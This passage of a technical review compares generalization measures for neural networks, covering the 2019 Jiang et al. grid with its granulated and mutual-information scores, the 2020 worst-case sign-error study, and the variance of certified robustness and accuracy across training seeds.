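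They did not test any networks from RobustBench, citing the computation required as one reason, and plan to do so later. On CIFAR-100, computing $R_{\text{norm}}$ took about three times as long as attacking the same images with 20 steps of PGD for ResNet18, and about a third longer for ViT-B-16. Speed is therefore no reason to prefer the measure to an attack. The tests also covered only four architectures with one network each, which is too few to show whether the measure ranks networks reliably.

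## Ten thousand networks ranked by generalization gap

In 2019, tests of generalization measures usually relied on a handful of networks, often on toy problems. Jiang and colleagues instead varied seven hyperparameters, trained a network for every combination of values, and checked which of more than 40 measures ranked the networks in order of their generalization gap. Later comparisons adopted much of their method, including the stopping rule and the scoring.

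### The grid

Each hyperparameter took three values:

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout (share of units switched off at random in training) | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Depth | 2, 4, 8 blocks |
| Width | 192, 384, 768 channels |
| Optimizer (rule for turning gradients into weight updates) | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Learning rate | 0.01, 0.032, 0.1 for SGD; 0.0001, 0.00032, 0.001 for the others |
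| Weight decay (penalty on large weights) | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005; for RMSProp the highest is 0.0003 |

Three values for each of seven hyperparameters give $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. The researchers trained a network with every combination, five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 runs come to 10,935 networks.

All the networks are small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position of the image. Each block has one layer with 3-by-3 filters and two with 1-by-1 filters. The networks needed batch normalization to reach a low loss reliably.

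### Stopping at a fixed loss

Training ended when the cross-entropy loss on the training images reached 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct class. Jiang and colleagues discarded the networks that never reached that loss, fewer than 5% of the total. The remaining networks all had training accuracy above 99%, but their generalization gaps differed widely.

The researchers trained every network to the same training loss rather than for the same number of passes through the data. With a fixed number of passes, networks that learn faster would end with a lower training loss, and the researchers noticed that this loss could then predict generalization very well by itself. They chose loss over training error as the stopping criterion because the error fluctuates more during training and can't distinguish between networks once it reaches zero.

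For the same reason, they left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images. Augmented networks tend to generalize better, and they often could not reach a loss of 0.01. A measure that reflects training loss would have ranked the networks correctly just by separating the augmented ones from the rest.

Even with the rule, final losses varied slightly around 0.01 because the researchers estimated the loss from 100 random batches. Checking it on the full training set at every step would have taken too much computation. This small variation was enough to give the training loss a weak positive correlation with the gap.

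A study of medical images shows how much can depend on when training stops. Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, trained classifiers for breast ultrasound images at seven depths, with 20 networks per depth. When they trained to 1% error, networks with more weights had smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.280. When they stopped as soon as accuracy on held-out images ceased to improve, the correlation was +0.331. (The second experiment also had fewer images and used dropout and batch normalization, so the stopping rule is not the only difference.)

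The reversal occurred because the shallowest networks had learned little when training stopped early. They classified 65.1% of training images and 61.9% of test images correctly, a gap of 3.2 points. The deepest networks classified 89.4% and 74.8% correctly, a gap of 14.7 points, although they were much more accurate on test images.

*Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) reports a related effect for disagreement, which is how often separately trained networks give different answers. Disagreement correlated more strongly with the generalization gap as the analysis excluded more of the networks with high training loss.

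### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. For $n$ networks,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Suppose four networks have gaps of 2, 5, 7 and 12 percent, and a measure gives them the values 1, 3, 2 and 4. There are six pairs. The first network has the lowest gap and value, so its three pairs agree. The fourth has the highest gap and value, so its pairs with the second and third networks also agree. The pair of the second and third networks disagrees, because the gap rises from 5 to 7 while the measure falls from 3 to 2. With five agreeing pairs and one disagreeing pair, $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

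If there are no ties, the share of agreeing pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is 83% here. A tied pair counts as neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Tau ignores the size of the differences, so it would be the same if the largest gap were 50 percent instead of 12. On the full grid of 2,187 networks, tau is calculated from about 2.4 million pairs.

### The granulated coefficient

Most of those pairs differ in several hyperparameters at once, so a measure can score well for a trivial reason. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that reflects a network's depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth. This measure reaches a tau of 0.362 because deeper networks had smaller gaps in this population.

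This measure uses only the number of layers, yet its overall tau of 0.362 would look respectable for a measure derived from theory. Two thirds of all pairs differ in depth. The remaining third are ordered at random and contribute about zero, so the pairs that differ in depth must have an average tau of about 0.54, which means that depth orders about 77% of them correctly.

The granulated coefficient compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. To obtain it for depth, one fixes the other six hyperparameters, which leaves a group of three networks with 2, 4 and 8 blocks. There are $3^6 = 729$ such groups. One computes tau within each group and averages the results:

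$$\psi_{\text{depth}} = \frac{1}{729}\sum_{\text{groups}} \tau(\text{group}).$$

The other six hyperparameters get their own coefficients in the same way, and the overall score is the average of all seven:

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i .$$

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) gives a smaller example with eight networks, one for each combination of two learning rates, two batch sizes and two optimizers. Scoring a measure on learning rate involves comparing four pairs of networks that differ only in learning rate. If the measure orders three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, its coefficient for learning rate is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

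The depth-only measure does badly on this score. Its coefficient for depth is about 0.91, but the other six are close to zero because the networks within each of those groups all have the same depth. The average of the seven is therefore about 0.13, apart from random variation. Jiang and colleagues report 0.11.

The granulated coefficient uses only 15,309 of the 2.4 million pairs, fewer than 1%, so it provides little information about networks that differ in several hyperparameters. The Fisher–Rao norm had a $\Psi$ of 0.154 but a tau of only 0.078. It predicted the effects of some single-hyperparameter changes but was close to chance when several hyperparameters changed together. Averaging across hyperparameters can also hide failures on individual ones, an objection that *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* raised a year later.

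The limit concerns causes: fixing six hyperparameters rules them out as common causes, but not the one that varies.

### The conditional mutual information test

Jiang and colleagues added a test meant to address common causes more directly. They adapted it from the Inductive Causation algorithm of Verma and Pearl (1991), which starts with a graph of possible links between variables. It removes the link between two variables if they become independent once some set of other variables is held fixed. The link in question here is the one between measure and gap. The test works as follows:

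1. Choose up to two hyperparameters to hold fixed, for example learning rate and batch size, and sort the networks into groups that share both values. With three values each, this gives nine groups.
2. For every pair of networks in a group, record whether the measure rises or falls from one to the other, and whether the gap rises or falls.
3. From the shares of the four possible results, calculate the mutual information, which says how much the direction of the measure reduces uncertainty about the direction of the gap.
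4. Average over the groups and divide by the uncertainty about the gap's direction, so that the score runs from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat for every choice of hyperparameters and keep the lowest score.

With $V_\mu$ and $V_g$ for the two directions, $S$ for the chosen hyperparameters and $U_S$ for their values, the result is

$$\mathcal{K}(\mu) = \min_{|S| \leq 2} \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)},$$

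where $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose both directions are equally likely and the measure agrees with the gap on 75% of pairs. The uncertainty about the gap is 1 bit beforehand and 0.81 bits once we know the direction of the measure, so the score is 0.19. A measure that agrees on only 25% of pairs also scores 0.19, because a consistently wrong direction is just as informative. The score therefore has to be read together with the sign of tau.

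The minimum is the important part of the test. If a measure predicts the gap only because both depend on depth, its score should drop to about zero once depth is fixed. The number of weights depends only on depth and width, so fixing both reduces its score to exactly zero.

The causal reading relies on the strong assumption that hyperparameters affect the gap only by changing some measurable property of the network. Even if that holds, the test can fix at most two of the seven hyperparameters, so the other five may still act as common causes. Fixing all seven would leave one network in each group and no pairs to compare. A measure may also pass because it correlates with the true cause. Jiang and colleagues describe the granulated coefficient as "only a small step" towards causal understanding, and the same caution applies to this test. Others still adopted it, and Mouton reports scores of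 this kind for entries to the 2020 prediction competition.

### Results by family

The table gives the three scores for a selection of measures on CIFAR-10. A positive correlation means that a higher value tends to go with a larger gap, as theory predicts for most of these measures. For reference, the last two rows give the scores for ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 or 5 percentage points.

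| Measure | Tau | $\Psi$ | $\mathcal{K}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Product of squared spectral norms | −0.559 | −0.482 | 0.042 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, distance from zero | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.023 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound, distance from zero | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.022 |
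| Adaptive worst-case sharpness, $1/\alpha'^2$ | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Adaptive average sharpness, $1/\sigma'^2$ | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.024 |
| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 | 0.013 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.004 |
| True gap with noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| True gap with noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

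The product of spectral norms correlated negatively with the generalization gap for all seven hyperparameters. Networks with larger products therefore generalized better, although the bounds that contain this product suggest the opposite. The coefficient was most negative for depth, at −0.909. Fixing depth also reduced the mutual information between the product and the gap from 0.239 to 0.104, so much of the product's information about the gap comes from the number of layers.

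Replacing the product of the squared layer norms with the depth times their geometric mean changes the coefficient for depth from −0.909 to +0.909. The other six coefficients stay the same, because both formulas rank networks of equal depth in the same order. For spectral norms, the change raises $\Psi$ only to −0.223. For Frobenius norms, it raises $\Psi$ from 0.117 to 0.378, which is nearly as high as the worst-case sharpness bound and puts the measure among the better ones.

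Distance from initialization also had the wrong sign, which conflicts with theories that favour solutions close to the starting point. Dropout explains part of this, because more dropout narrowed the gap but went with a greater distance, giving a coefficient of −0.833. Jiang and colleagues also suspected weight decay, since it pulls weights towards zero rather than their starting values, but the correlation was still negative among networks trained without it. The path norm was the exception among the norms, with a positive coefficient for every hyperparameter.

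On ultrasound images, by contrast, Vakanski and Xian found a positive correlation of 0.406 for the product of spectral norms among the networks trained to 1% error. They varied only depth, so their comparison is nearly the same as the one that produced the −0.909 above. The sign evidently depends on the architecture and training, which makes the product hard to use as a general predictor.

**Margins.** The inverse output margin was weak, and its sign is unclear: $\Psi$ is 0.121 in the main results and −0.121 in the appendix.

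**Sharpness.** Adaptive worst-case sharpness did best overall. Its tau of 0.484 means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. All seven of its coefficients were positive, from 0.148 for dropout to 0.824 for depth. Its $\Psi$ was slightly higher than that of the true gap with 2 points of noise, but its tau was much lower. Jiang and colleagues also report that it has the highest mutual information of all measures, but in their full table a spectral bound with a negative correlation scores marginally higher, 0.056 against 0.054. A measure that agreed with the gap on about 64% of pairs would also score 0.054, so the evidence for a direct link is modest even for the best measure.

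The PAC-Bayes and worst-case bounds combine sharpness with the size of the weights, but including the size seems to add little. Removing it changes $\Psi$ from 0.360 to 0.346 for the average version and from 0.398 to 0.406 for the worst-case version. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the problem was merging the two quantities into one number. They kept the quantities separate, considered only pairs in which one network was both less sharp and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger gap.

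For ResNet18 networks without batch normalization, using the norm of the weights as complexity, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when sharpness was the curvature at the minimum, but in only 3.4% when sharpness was measured with large disturbances. That supports the 2019 study's choice to disturb the weights until training error reaches 10%. When Cheng and colleagues pooled networks from eight combinations of architecture and optimizer, the rate for large disturbances rose to about 27% with the norm of the weights, but was only 6 to 7% with the size of the network's class scores as complexity.

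These low rates are not comparable to a tau of 0.4 because they leave out every pair of networks that sharpness and complexity rank in opposite orders. The 2026 study also measures the gap in loss rather than in error. Larger class scores raise the loss on wrong answers even if the number of errors stays the same, which may explain some of the success of that complexity measure. For one architecture, WideResNet without batch normalization, the best combinations still failed in more than a quarter of pairs.

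**Optimization.** Networks that needed more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps, but the number of further steps to 0.01 was almost unrelated to the gap. The coefficients for steps to 0.1 were strongest for dropout (−0.861) and batch size (−0.664). More dropout both slows training and narrows the gap, which plausibly explains the dropout correlation. Networks with more gradient noise, the variation of the gradient between batches at the end of training, tended to have larger gaps, with a positive coefficient for every hyperparameter.

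The input-gradient norm does not appear in the main results, but it averaged a tau of 0.384 and a $\Psi$ of 0.337 over the five runs, better than the path norm.

Most of these scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the grid. Over five runs, adaptive worst-case sharpness had an average $\Psi$ of 0.512 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and on SVHN it reached 0.517. Gradient noise was less stable, and its average $\Psi$ fell to 0.221. Stopping training at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01 had a larger effect than repeating the grid. The $\Psi$ of adaptive worst-case sharpness dropped to 0.256, and the path norm overtook it with 0.345.

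The study also includes a baseline that is hard to beat and uses no measurements of the network. For each hyperparameter, Jiang and colleagues took a rule of thumb, such as that more dropout or a higher learning rate narrows the gap, and scored it on the groups where that hyperparameter varies. The coefficients were 0.969 for dropout, 0.909 for depth, 0.735 for weight decay, 0.733 for learning rate, 0.652 for batch size, 0.171 for width and −0.055 for optimizer. Their average is 0.59, higher than the $\Psi$ of any measure. A measure could therefore do well on the granulated coefficient just by changing with each hyperparameter in the expected direction. Later work also found settings in which sharpness fails.

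### What the grid leaves out

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small and don't resemble those in production. All are convolutional image classifiers, and none are residual networks, whose shortcut connections were already standard in 2019. The three values for each hyperparameter also cover a narrow range, because the researchers tuned learning rates and weight decay to suit each optimizer. A measure that works on these networks may therefore fail on networks trained with more unusual settings.

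The restriction to classification could affect the sign of a result. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024), which also reports granulated coefficients, includes networks that predict a continuous quantity. The norm of the weights had the strongest correlation with the gap in every experiment, but the correlation was positive for those networks and negative for classifiers.

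Each ranking also covers only one dataset and one amount of training data. Zhang and Louis compared learning curves for the PAC-Bayes bound measured from zero on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The bound was nearly the same for all three, although the networks' test errors clearly differed. So a measure can rank networks on CIFAR-10 fairly well without reflecting how hard the data are. They also note that large comparisons often check only whether the measure and the gap change in the same direction, so a measure that changes a thousandfold when the gap barely changes can still get a perfect score.

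In practice, few networks stop training at a fixed training loss, so outside this grid a ranking by gap can differ from a ranking by accuracy on new data. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) found that the correlation between test error and the gap can even reverse. In its experiments, measures of weight size predicted the gap, while measures of the shape of the weight matrices' spectra predicted model quality.

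## Judging measures by their worst case

The granulated coefficient averages over thousands of small groups of networks, so a measure can score well on it and still be wrong every time in some of those groups. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues raised this objection in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) and proposed scoring each measure by the hyperparameter change it predicts worst. They tested 24 measures on about 10,000 trained networks, comparing about 1.6 million pairs, and found that every measure failed completely for at least one hyperparameter change.

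### The networks and the measures

The networks resemble those of the 2019 study, and training stops at the same loss. Five things vary:

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.0016, 0.0032, 0.0063, 0.01 |
| Depth | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 blocks of three layers |
| Width | 200, 250, 300, 350, 400 filters |
| Training-set size | 6,250, 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 images |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, SVHN |

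These values give 1,000 training settings. Dziugaite and colleagues trained each one with ten seeds and dropped 300 of the 10,000 runs because they didn't reach the required loss or training accuracy. They used SGD with momentum throughout, without dropout, weight decay or data augmentation.

The 24 measures are the number of weights, the inverse output margin, fourteen measures built from spectral or Frobenius norms, two path norms, and six PAC-Bayes measures that use random noise in the weights. The study did not test worst-case sharpness, including the adaptive version that did best in 2019. Because the training sets differ in size, the researchers also replaced every measure $C$ with $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training images. Many generalization bounds have this form.

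### Environments and sign-error

An environment is a pair of training settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as two blocks against three with everything else equal. Ten seeds for each setting give 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of networks to compare. Let $C$ and $G$ be the measure and the generalization gap of one network in a pair, and $C'$ and $G'$ those of the other. The sign-error of the measure in environment $e$ is

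$$\text{SE}(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \text{sgn}(G' - G)\cdot\text{sgn}(C' - C)\,\big],$$

where the average runs over the seeds. A pair contributes 0 if the measure and the gap change in the same direction, 1 if they change in opposite directions, and ½ if either is tied. Sign-error is therefore the share of pairs that the measure orders wrongly, and guessing gives 0.5. The robust sign-error is the highest value in a whole family $\mathcal{F}$ of environments:

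$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \text{SE}(e).$$

Averaging the sign-error over the environments, instead of taking the worst case, gives the counterpart of the granulated coefficient $\Psi$, rescaled to $(1-\Psi)/2$. The best measure of 2019 had a $\Psi$ of 0.516, which corresponds to an average sign-error of 0.24.

Suppose there are ten environments, each with 100 pairs. Measure A orders 95 pairs correctly in nine of the environments, but orders all 100 wrongly in the tenth, where depth goes from four blocks to five. Its average sign-error is (9 × 0.05 + 1)/10 = 0.145, which corresponds to a $\Psi$ of 0.71, well above that of any measure in the 2019 study, but its robust sign-error is 1. Measure B orders 70 pairs correctly in every environment, so its average and robust sign-errors are both 0.30, which makes it worse than A on average but better in the worst case.

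The grid contains 8,000 pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter. The total of 1.6 million comparisons corresponds to counting each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of environments to 16,000 but does not change any sign-error.

### Discarding differences below the noise

A test set of 10,000 images gives only an estimate of a network's gap. If two estimates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, the order may depend on which images happen to be in the test set, and it would be unfair to expect a measure to predict it. Dziugaite and colleagues call this Monte Carlo noise. They weight each pair by how certain its order is, using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value. With $m$ now the number of test images, the probability that the observed order is correct is at least

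$$\chi = \big(1 - 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}\big)^2, \qquad \epsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\hat{G} - \hat{G}'|,$$

where $\hat{G}$ and $\hat{G}'$ are the estimated gaps. The weight of the pair is $\chi - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. With 10,000 test images, a pair has no weight until the gaps differ by 1.96 percentage points. The weight is 0.33 at 2.5 points and practically at its maximum of 0.5 by 5 points.

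This filter is strict. If two networks each misclassify about 12% of new images, the difference between their estimated errors has a standard error of about half a percentage point. A one-point difference is then probably real, but the filter discards it. The study therefore tests whether measures predict fairly large changes in the gap.

Some environments have few pairs left after this step. The researchers calculate an effective sample size from the weights $\kappa_i$,

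$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \kappa_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \kappa_i^2},$$

and drop the environment if it is below 12. When all remaining pairs have equal weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is simply their number. Width lost the most environments: only 328 of 4,000, or 8.2%, survived. Even the narrowest networks had far more weights than they needed, so adding filters barely changed the gap.

Dziugaite and colleagues also calculated the results without the filter. Filtering lowered the average sign-error of many measures but had no visible effect on the maximum. Noise from the test set therefore explains some of the average error, but it does not seem to explain the complete failures.

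### Where the measures fail

Each of the 24 measures has a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that it orders every remaining pair wrongly in at least one environment. Some measures still had low sign-errors in a large share of the environments. The researchers looked at each hyperparameter separately to find where the failures lie.

Most measures correctly predict that more training images narrow the gap, partly because they divide by $m$. Going from 6,250 to 50,000 images shrinks $\sqrt{C/m}$ by a factor of 2.8 if $C$ stays the same, so the measure can rise only if $C$ grows more than eightfold. Some measures built from Frobenius norms did rise with more data, mostly in shallow networks with few filters.

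The division helps the number of weights even more, since $C$ is then the same for every training-set size. One reviewer of the draft of *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* called it a surprising finding that this measure was the best on average. The measure does not change with the learning rate or dataset, so it ties on those comparisons and scores 0.5.

**Depth.** Every measure has a maximum of 1, and many fail in most depth environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures do better, including the adaptive flatness measure $1/\sigma'^2$, which scales the noise to the size of each weight. It predicts the change from three blocks to four well but fails completely from four to five. No environments for the change from five to six passed the filter. Almost all of the adaptive measure's failures are on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

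On SVHN alone, the path norm predicted every depth change correctly. The PAC-Bayes bound measured from zero had a sign-error above 0.01 in only ten depth environments. All ten involved the widest networks (350 or 400 filters), the two lowest learning rates and the smallest training set. An average would have shown that the bound usually works but hidden this specific pattern of failures, which theorists can try to explain.

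**Width.** All measures have a maximum sign-error close to 1 in the few environments that remain. On SVHN, the PAC-Bayes bound had a sign-error above 0.01 in 16 width environments. All 16 had two blocks, one of the three highest learning rates and fewer than 50,000 training images.

**Learning rate.** Measures based on norms do better than the others, although none is reliable in every environment.

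Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether the measures can predict the size of the gap. For each measure, they fitted a single line that minimized the error in the worst of the 1,000 training settings. Many measures beat a constant prediction, and some of the PAC-Bayes and path-norm measures did best. The measures therefore carry information about the gap that holds across settings, even though each one sometimes predicts the wrong direction of change. Average errors were nearly the same for all measures, but worst-case errors differed more, so they distinguished the measures better in this test.

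Vakanski and Xian applied the robust sign-error to their breast-ultrasound networks. Their seven depths gave only 21 pairs of settings, with 400 pairs of networks in each, but many measures still had a maximum error of 1. Complete failures can evidently appear without searching thousands of environments. The flatness and path-norm measures were the most robust, and the Frobenius norms were the least.

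### Conflicts with the 2019 results

Both large studies found that path norms and PAC-Bayes flatness do well on average and that spectral norms do badly, but their results for depth conflict. In the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, the path norm had a coefficient of 0.934 for depth, so it ordered about 97% of pairs correctly. The adaptive flatness measure had a coefficient of 0.896, or about 95% of pairs. In the 2020 study, no measure did much better than a coin flip on average when depth changed on CIFAR-10.

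The learning-rate results also conflict. In 2019, the coefficient was 0.705 for the PAC-Bayes bound measured from zero, 0.049 for the path norm and −0.718 for distance from initialization, but in 2020 norms did better.

Dziugaite and colleagues give three reasons even their averages are not directly comparable with those from the 2019 study. They pooled CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while the 2019 study analysed them separately. They discarded differences below the noise level, while the 2019 scores include every pair. The networks also differ, most obviously because the majority in 2019 used dropout and none in 2020 did.

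The hyperparameter ranges matter too. Jiang and colleagues doubled the depth from two blocks to four to eight, which probably changes the gap more clearly than the single extra block that separates many of the 2020 settings. They also used three optimizers, with learning rates for SGD up to 0.1, ten times the highest rate in 2020. The two studies can therefore disagree about depth without either being in error, and their disagreement shows that a coefficient above 0.9 in one population of small convolutional networks is weak evidence about another, even when the dataset is the same.

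### Whether the worst case is the right standard

Dziugaite and colleagues judge a measure by its maximum error because they want a theory of generalization, which should explain why some networks do better on new data than others. If a theory predicts that adding a block will narrow the generalization gap, and the gap widens for every seed, the theory is wrong about that change, however many others it gets right. In their words, a theory "is as strong as its weakest part". They ask a theory to cover only a specified family of environments, not every possible network, so one that fails on CIFAR-10 may still be a good theory for SVHN.

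Later work supports looking for failures. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 networks on FashionMNIST with the Adam optimizer and changed only the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 0.1 and rose and fell irregularly as the training set grew. At 0.001, it started between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude, although test error barely differed between the two. The path norm was among the better measures on average in both the 2019 and 2020 studies, but the 2020 study could not have revealed this problem because its grid used only SGD.

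One reviewer of *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* remained unconvinced and wrote that the method was "only poetically justified". Another objected that the maximum depends on how finely the researchers divide the hyperparameters. A grid with only two widths, for example, might give different results.

The study's appendix supports the second objection. The researchers merged all environments with the same change, such as going from two blocks to three, regardless of the other hyperparameters. The maximum for the adaptive flatness measure and for the path norm over the margin then fell well below 1. They rightly treat this as evidence that averaging hides failures, but it also means that the conclusion "no measure is robust" depends on how the grid is divided. A defender of the maximum could reply that a finer grid tests the theory more strictly and that the score should reflect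 this.

A third reviewer thought the method was very close to the 2019 conditional mutual information test, which also keeps only an extreme value. But the 2019 test averages over the values of the hyperparameters it holds fixed, so a measure that fails at only one learning rate could pass it and still fail the 2020 test.

The maximum is also severe because a large set of environments is likely to include even rare failures. Suppose a measure works in 99% of environments and fails completely in a random 1%. In a set of 1,000 environments, the chance of finding no failure is about one in 23,000. The robust sign-error would almost certainly be 1, the same as for a measure that fails everywhere. The researchers therefore also report the 90th percentile, the sign-error that 90% of environments do not exceed.

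Chance can cause additional failures when only a few networks determine the result. If all 100 pairs count, an unrelated measure would order all of them wrongly in only about one in 185,000 environments. But if only two networks in one setting have unusually large gaps, the only pairs that pass the filter might be their 20 pairs with the ten networks of the other setting. The effective sample size would then be 20, above the cutoff of 12, yet an unrelated measure would order all 20 pairs wrongly in one in 66 such environments. This is because the pairs share networks and so provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Chance could therefore explain some isolated failures, but it is a poor explanation for the PAC-Bayes bound's failures on SVHN, because those for depth all occurred in one corner of the grid and those for width in another.

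For someone who only wants to choose a good network, a measure that is usually right may be enough. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested both standards on CIFAR-10 networks with three convolutional architectures. Their outcome was the difference between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on corrupted or slightly perturbed test images. For one architecture, similar to that of the 2019 and 2020 studies, many measures had an average sign-error near or above 0.5 when the learning rate changed, and the error was much higher in some environments. More measures did well when weight decay changed.

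Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. They scored each choice from 0 (the smallest gap in the set) to 1 (the largest). Sharpness multiplied by the distance from initialization averaged 0.132, the input-gradient norm averaged 0.135, and a random choice averaged 0.394. Both measures were therefore useful for selection, even though many measures in the experiment could not reliably predict the effect of the learning rate.

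Their advantage over ordinary validation is less clear. Picking the network with the highest accuracy on held-out clean images gave an average of 0.178. The 95% interval for that average, 0.111 to 0.255, overlaps the sharpness measure's interval of 0.084 to 0.188. The comparison includes only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit the researchers did not fix in advance. A network with a small gap can still have low accuracy on corrupted images, so the chosen network may not be the one a user would want. Nakai and colleagues advise checking a measure on the hyperparameter one plans to vary. For a search over weight decay, a measure's failures on learning rate matter little, and a good average over all hyperparameters does not guarantee that the measure will work for weight decay.

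## Repeating training with different seeds and averaging

Networks trained with the same settings can have almost the same accuracy but very different robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the seed. They trained ten more to tell whether photographs of the surface of Mars show frost. They ran α,β-CROWN, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image up to a given size can alter a network's answer, on the first 100 test images for each task. Certified robustness is the share of images for which the program completes the proof within five minutes.

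| Images | Budget per pixel | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between two halves of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
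| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

Test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on the Mars images, partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. An image also counts as uncertified if the program runs out of time, so some of the variation in how many images are certified may come from how easy the networks are to verify.

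The MNIST spread is large partly because certified robustness falls steeply as the budget grows, so a network that tolerates slightly smaller changes than another can score far lower at a fixed budget. If tolerance follows a bell curve both across images and across seeds, the MNIST figures fit a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0009, an eighth of the middle budget. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also suggests that distances vary less than these scores. With five seeds on MNIST, the length of adversarial changes varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed.

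Le and Cao compared their results with 11 papers on improving certified robustness, whose largest reported gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gives confidence intervals, and every gain is smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. But Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, and networks trained specifically for certification may vary less. The comparison is therefore a reason to repeat those experiments with more seeds, but it does not show that the gains are noise.

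### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

A network can do well on a test set because it is better or because the test set happens to suit it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated these two causes for ordinary accuracy by training a residual network on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images in half and found that the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

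Jordan estimates the true variance, meaning the variance in accuracy on unlimited new images, by subtracting what independent errors would produce:

$$\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 \approx \text{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of test images and $p_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. Independent errors alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149, and the estimate of the true one is 0.033. Shorter training gave a different result. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points.

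The generalization gap should have a similar variance across seeds in networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. This variance may have been larger in the 2019 and 2020 grids, which did not use data augmentation. Jordan found that removing augmentation produced 3.5 times as much variance as removing 80% of the training data, although each change lowered accuracy to about 87.5%.

Le and Cao applied the same test to certified robustness with 50 images in each half. On MNIST, the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966, so the networks themselves differ in certified robustness. On the Mars images, the correlations ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. If the correlation between halves is $r$, a share $2r/(1+r)$ of the variance between seeds on all 100 images should carry over to another 100. At a budget of 0.0006, this share is 47%,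 and counting only that share reduces the standard deviation from 5.9 points to about 4.1.

Le and Cao doubt that adding test data would solve the problem. That seems right for MNIST, but on the Mars images about half the variance at this budget appears to come from the choice of images, and more images would reduce that share. Ten networks are too few to be sure, since the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.311 runs from about −0.40 to 0.79.

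### Seed variance on corrupted and attacked images

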